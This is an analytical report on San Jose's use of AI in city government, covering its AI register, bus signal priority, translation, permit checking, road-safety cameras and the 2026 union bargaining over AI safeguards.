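San Jose has kept its AI register since January 2023, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide (2024), a directory of civic technology projects. In the self-assessment, the city described the register as a list of approved AI systems "that impact the public". The handbook describes it more broadly, as covering the AI systems the city deploys. Under the handbook's rules, staff publish the approved proposal, impact assessment form and FactSheet for each system, and archive the entry when the city retires the system.

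None of these sources gives the number of systems now in the register, so they cannot show how much of the city's AI it covers. The rules make some gaps likely. The register excludes rejected proposals and, under the narrower description, tools that affect only staff. Low-risk products that skip the full assessment may have no form or FactSheet to publish. AI features added in software updates will also be missing if no one reports them.

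The handbook does not exempt police tools. It lists licence-plate readers and predictive policing among the systems that require a review, so they should enter the register once approved. But San Jose police have used plate readers on patrol cars since 2006, and the city approved its fixed cameras before the register began. The handbook does not specify whether staff must add older systems, so it is unclear whether the plate readers have entries. The city publishes their protocol and annual reports separately.

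The separate page can also be out of date. It has included an August 2022 protocol under which police keep license plate data for a year. A council agenda for 10 March 2026, copied by tldrgov, proposed cutting this to 30 days and banning cameras that record vehicles entering or leaving places of worship or clinics that mainly provide abortions. Tldrgov marks the item as approved, but its label is not an official record of the vote.

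San Francisco's inventory has a firmer legal basis. The city's *Ordinance No. 288-24* (2024) provides for a public list of the AI the city uses, with reporting requirements and enforcement measures. Departments and vendors answer 22 standard questions about each technology under Chapter 22J of the administrative code, according to the city's *San Francisco AI Use Inventory (Chapter 22J)*. The answers can be downloaded as a dataset, which should make systems easier to compare than separate forms would.

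San Jose's register depends on the handbook, which the CIO manages. The 2024 policy requires staff to follow the handbook but does not mention the register, so officials could narrow or end the register without asking the council to change a law. San Francisco's officials would need a new ordinance to remove their requirement.

San Francisco still described its AI inventory as preliminary in a catalogue entry updated in February 2026, more than a year after the ordinance that required it. San Jose had started its register three years earlier without a law requiring it to.

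## Mayor Mahan's AI programme and what the deployments have shown

Matt Mahan, San Jose's mayor as of October 2026, presents AI mainly as a way to get more out of a small workforce. "We can serve many more people with the same amount of tax dollars," he said of building permits in Axios' *What SF can learn from San Jose's AI deployment*. In April 2026, while running for governor of California with strong support from technology executives, he told Macasero that AI should not be "deployed as a labor replacement" and that the city would still need people.

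These two promises are hard to keep together when money is short. If AI lets five employees do the work of six, the city can serve more residents or leave the sixth job empty. San Jose imposed a targeted hiring freeze in late 2025 and faced a $56 million deficit in spring 2026.

Mahan wants San Jose's city hall to use AI more than any other, as Bloomberg Law reported in *San Jose Mayor Angles to Create ‘Most AI-Enabled City Hall’* (2025). Part of his programme is economic development. *How San Jose’s Mayor Is Working to Build an AI Capital* (Akinnibi, 2025) reports that the city has offered up to $50,000 to early-stage AI start-ups that moved there. The city also opened an Innovation Hub, an online portal where vendors can propose ideas at any time, with monthly pitch days. It runs AI training for its own staff, and its AI for All courses involve Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Bay Area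 Council, a business association. The grants may attract companies and the courses may teach useful skills, but whether AI improves city services depends on the systems the city has deployed.

### Buses, translation and permits

Akinnibi reports that Mahan considers bus signal priority one of the city's most successful uses of AI. LYT's software uses sensors on buses and traffic signals to predict when a bus will reach a junction, then lengthens or shortens the lights so the bus is less likely to meet a red one. The city first tried it on two routes. By July 2025 it covered nearly 150 stoplights and had cut riders' travel times by 20%, according to Bloomberg Law, and Mahan said the city would extend it everywhere.

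This is the best support for Mahan's argument about tax dollars. If four buses share a route and each takes 60 minutes for a round trip, one comes every 15 minutes. If the round trip falls to 48 minutes, the same buses and drivers can provide one every 12 minutes. Mahan says frequency and speed raise ridership, but faster buses alone don't show that ridership has risen.

The 20% figure would be more convincing with a published comparison of the same routes at the same hours, with the system on and off. Data on how much longer drivers on the cross streets wait would also help. Nobody outside the city and its supplier appears to have published such a comparison.

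The city clerk's office introduced Wordly's live translation in spring 2024. The software transcribes speech at council meetings, translates it and sends captions to phones, computers and video displays. Mahan said in *Why San Jose is betting on AI* (Andrews, 2024) that about 40% of residents were born abroad and more than half of households speak a language other than English at home.

The city invited community organisations to try the service and report back to the clerk, Toni Taber. One person who uses English at work told Taber how exciting it was to hear a council meeting in her native language. Colleagues in other departments were asking to use the software for their own meetings. These responses show demand for the service but don't measure its accuracy, and Wordly's FactSheet gives only broad ranges. The most useful test would be for bilingual residents to check the translations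 of an actual San Jose meeting, particularly in Vietnamese. Mahan's office has another reason to care about Vietnamese, because the city has used Vietnamese text from residents' enquiries to improve a separate Google translation model.

CivCheck, the permit software, checks an application against the requirements before a planner considers it. The city uses it for homeowners' applications to build accessory dwelling units, which are small second homes on the same plot as the main house. Mahan told Axios that the city returns more than 90% of these applications for missing or incomplete information, and that applicants and staff can then exchange emails for weeks or months.

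The city began the pilot in autumn 2025, with staff still reviewing every application by hand. Mahan hoped to give applicants direct access as early as 2026. The 90% figure is a baseline from before CivCheck. If the software works, the share of returned applications should fall. The city should also count how often CivCheck passes an application that a planner then sends back, because a homeowner who trusted the software would be worse off than one who expected to make corrections. In April 2026 StateScoop listed building permits among the city's pilot programmes but gave no results.

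### An AI platform for 7,000 employees

Kimberly Lucas, a public policy professor at Northeastern University, told Axios that local governments were testing "really, really narrow use cases" where technology can free up time. CivCheck fits that description, but the platform San Jose set out to buy in the same season does not.

The City of San José announced in *San José to Release RFP for Generative AI Platform* (2025) that it would invite bids on 17 October 2025 for a generative AI system for all 7,000 employees. Staff would use it to summarise contracts, draft reports, write and check code, and analyse data. The system would connect to the city's internal systems, and employees with no programming experience could use it to build their own chatbot assistants. Mahan said the city was working to "integrate generative AI into everything we do at City Hall".

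That would go well beyond the ChatGPT licences the city began issuing in January 2025. It would also be hard to fit into the city's AI review, which assumes that a department proposes one system for one purpose. On this platform, a clerk could build an assistant in an afternoon and share it with fifty colleagues. Each colleague would be responsible for checking its output, but they might not know which documents the clerk had given it. The city asked for administrative and privacy controls, which could limit what these assistants can access, but it would still have to decide when an assistant built by staff needs its own review.

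The city named no supplier in its announcement, and San José Spotlight reported in March 2026 that the city was still looking for one. It is unclear whether the city has awarded the contract. Mahan said in October 2025 that trained employees were already automating routine parts of their jobs, but he didn't say how much time this saved.

### The road cameras

San Jose's most publicised deployment is the Road Safety Conditions Pilot, which the Information Technology Department has run with the Transportation Department since 2023. Cameras on city vehicles film the streets, and an AI model looks for potholes, illegal dumping, parking violations and vehicles that people live in. The city has 1,500 miles of roads. Its staff spend hundreds of hours a month looking for problems, and residents report others by app, phone or email, according to Arias, communications manager at US Ignite, a nonprofit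 that advises the city on the pilot. The system is eventually meant to send reports to the right department automatically.

Looking for lived-in vehicles is the most sensitive part. The city had earlier refused a vendor's cameras for tracking chronically homeless people. This system looks for vehicles rather than following individuals, and it blurs faces, addresses and licence plates. Blurring makes it harder to identify someone from an image, but it does not hide where a vehicle is parked, which a towing crew or an outreach worker would need to know.

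The city asked residents about the pilot in two webinars in February 2025, at a street festival that June and in a survey. Arias reports that respondents were comfortable with the AI only if people oversaw it. Some worried that the footage would capture sensitive information and that someone could misuse it. The project team responded with strict privacy controls, including face blurring, and paid more attention to bike lanes.

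A diagram in the same article shows a future version of the system in which nobody has to confirm the AI's detections. That conflicts with the condition residents set. It might be reasonable to skip the check for a pothole, since an error would at worst waste a repair crew's trip, but that is harder to justify for a report that someone is living in a van.

The survey probably missed the people with most at stake, those who live in their vehicles, because they were less likely to hear about the city's webinars or the festival. The city aimed the webinars at groups such as cycling clubs, and the festival was for walking and cycling on closed streets, so it is not surprising that many respondents wanted safer bike lanes.

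The City of San José published the first results in *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* (September 2025). The system identified potholes with 97% accuracy and trash or debris with 88%. The city published no results for parking violations or lived-in vehicles, two of the four original targets. It also did not publish the number of images in the test, how many contained a pothole, how many potholes the system missed, or the definition of accuracy used.

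Without those numbers, 97% could describe a very good system or a useless one. Imagine a test with 1,000 photographs of roads, of which 30 show a pothole. If accuracy means the share of photographs that the system labels correctly, all three of these invented systems score 97%:

| System | Potholes found | Potholes missed | False alarms | Photographs labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 | 0 | 970 |
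| B | 15 | 15 | 15 | 970 |
| C | 30 | 0 | 30 | 970 |

System A never reports a pothole, and gets its score because most photographs don't show one. System C finds every pothole, but half the time it sends out a crew, there is no pothole to fix. A city would want C, or perhaps B, but A would be useless to it.

San Jose's 97% figure may instead be the share of the system's pothole reports that were correct, in which case the system could still miss many potholes. Or it may be the share of potholes in the test that the system found, in which case it could still raise many false alarms. The city could clarify which it meant by publishing a few counts, as it did for its licence-plate cameras.

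The city reported 97% accuracy for potholes alone, but Macasero applied the figure more broadly in 2026, writing that the cameras identify potholes, spot parking violations and flag illegal dumping, "with the city reporting 97% accuracy".

Mahan said the pilot had proven that the city could identify and fix street problems before they affected residents. The published results cover only identification. To support the rest of his claim, the city would need to show that crews repaired potholes sooner, or repaired ones that nobody had reported.

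By then, a second phase had begun with a $260,000 grant from the Toyota Mobility Foundation. The city is adding cameras to vehicles such as street sweepers and training the model to detect obstructions in bike lanes and on sidewalks. Researchers at San José State University have built a model that detects traffic cones and construction signs. The city is also building a shared database of road images through the GovAI Coalition so other cities can train their own systems. The database may be more valuable than the pilot's accuracy score, because other cities could use the images to run tests that San Jose has not published.

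### The dispute over jobs

When the council voted in April 2026 to make the coalition a nonprofit, Councilmember Peter Ortiz warned that AI could discriminate against marginalised communities and city employees, and asked for protections. Macasero reports that Ortiz also pointed to Silicon Valley companies shrinking the teams that had built their AI tools.

The city's unions were already asking for protections in their contracts. In March, AFSCME Local 101, which represents about 3,400 city employees, proposed barring the city from using AI to replace workers. It also wanted limits on AI in hiring and performance monitoring, and a joint committee to review new systems before the city deployed them. John Tucker, a senior representative for the union, told San José Spotlight that critical mistakes were likely when managers imposed technology without asking the people who do the work. Tucker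 was especially worried about call-centre chatbots, whose errors can create more work for staff.

Demetria Machado, chief of staff in the City Manager's Office, replied that the city was taking a responsible approach, and that it offered training and did not require anyone to use AI. Machado added that AI helps a large city with limited staff maintain its services.

The full demands appear in IFPTE Local 21's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Change*, dated 19 March 2026. Local 21 represents San Jose's engineers, architects, maintenance supervisors and managers, and was negotiating at the same time. The document names AFSCME Local 101 as the union, so the two unions probably shared a draft. The demands would have required the city to give 180 days' notice before inviting bids for any AI, and to finish bargaining before buying, testing or piloting it. They would also have barred the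 city from using AI for new functions that might otherwise have led to new union jobs.

Those terms would have slowed the city considerably. To invite bids for the staff AI platform on 17 October 2025, it would have had to notify the unions by 20 April. The proposal also required the notice to describe a system's data practices and security, but said the city could not "engage vendors in any manner" until bargaining ended, so staff would have had to explain a product without asking its maker for a FactSheet.

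The city first replied in writing on 9 April, in *City Counterproposal to IFPTE Proposal #16* (2026). It accepted that AI would not be the sole factor in hiring, promotion, discipline or evaluation, and offered one meeting a year about technology. The counterproposal did not mention layoffs.

On 7 May, IFPTE Local 21 submitted a much shorter proposal that dropped the 180 days, the joint committee and the clause about future jobs. The union still demanded that bargaining come before deployment and that no one be laid off solely because of AI.

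Two weeks later the City of San José offered to "consider" retraining and reassignment before any layoffs caused by AI, and to meet twice a year about vulnerable jobs. The city's *City Comprehensive Package Proposal D* (2026), dated 4 June, went a little further and promised to use those measures as far as its resources and operational needs allowed. That condition matters because a city is most likely to lay people off when its resources are short.

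The June offer also starts from the possibility that AI "will result in workforce reductions". Mahan had said two months earlier that the city should not use AI to replace labour, but the city's negotiators had not put that into any of these three offers. The offers covered layoffs but not jobs that the city leaves empty when someone quits. With a hiring freeze in place, leaving jobs empty is the easier way to shrink a workforce.

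The city made its last, best and final offer later in June, and both unions called for mediation, according to their announcement, *Clock Ticking on San Jose Worker Contracts as City Council Eyes July* (PR Newswire, 2026). In *What We're Fighting For* (2026), IFPTE Local 21 dismissed the proposed meetings as "not enough" and demanded an enforceable duty to bargain before the city deploys AI. Mediation failed in July. When members voted in August on whether to authorise a strike, the two sides still disagreed about both AI and pay (KQED, *San José Strike Vote This Week Could Set Up a Major Work*, 2026). On 1 September, unions and community groups launched a wider campaign on workplace technology outside City Hall (San José Spotlight, *South Bay coalition wants to protect workers from tech*, 2026).

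The city and the two unions reached a tentative three-year deal in October, which averted the strike. According to KQED's *San José Averts Strike With Tentative Labor Deal*, the deal includes raises of 3% a year, a possible extra 1% in the third year, a one-time 1% bonus and safeguards on the use of AI. The council was expected to approve it by the end of the month.

How much the unions won on AI depends on the wording of those safeguards. If they resemble the June offer, employees have a promise about hiring and discipline, some help before layoffs, and regular meetings. If they include bargaining before deployment, the unions can delay a system they object to, and the city will have to involve them much earlier than its AI review does now.
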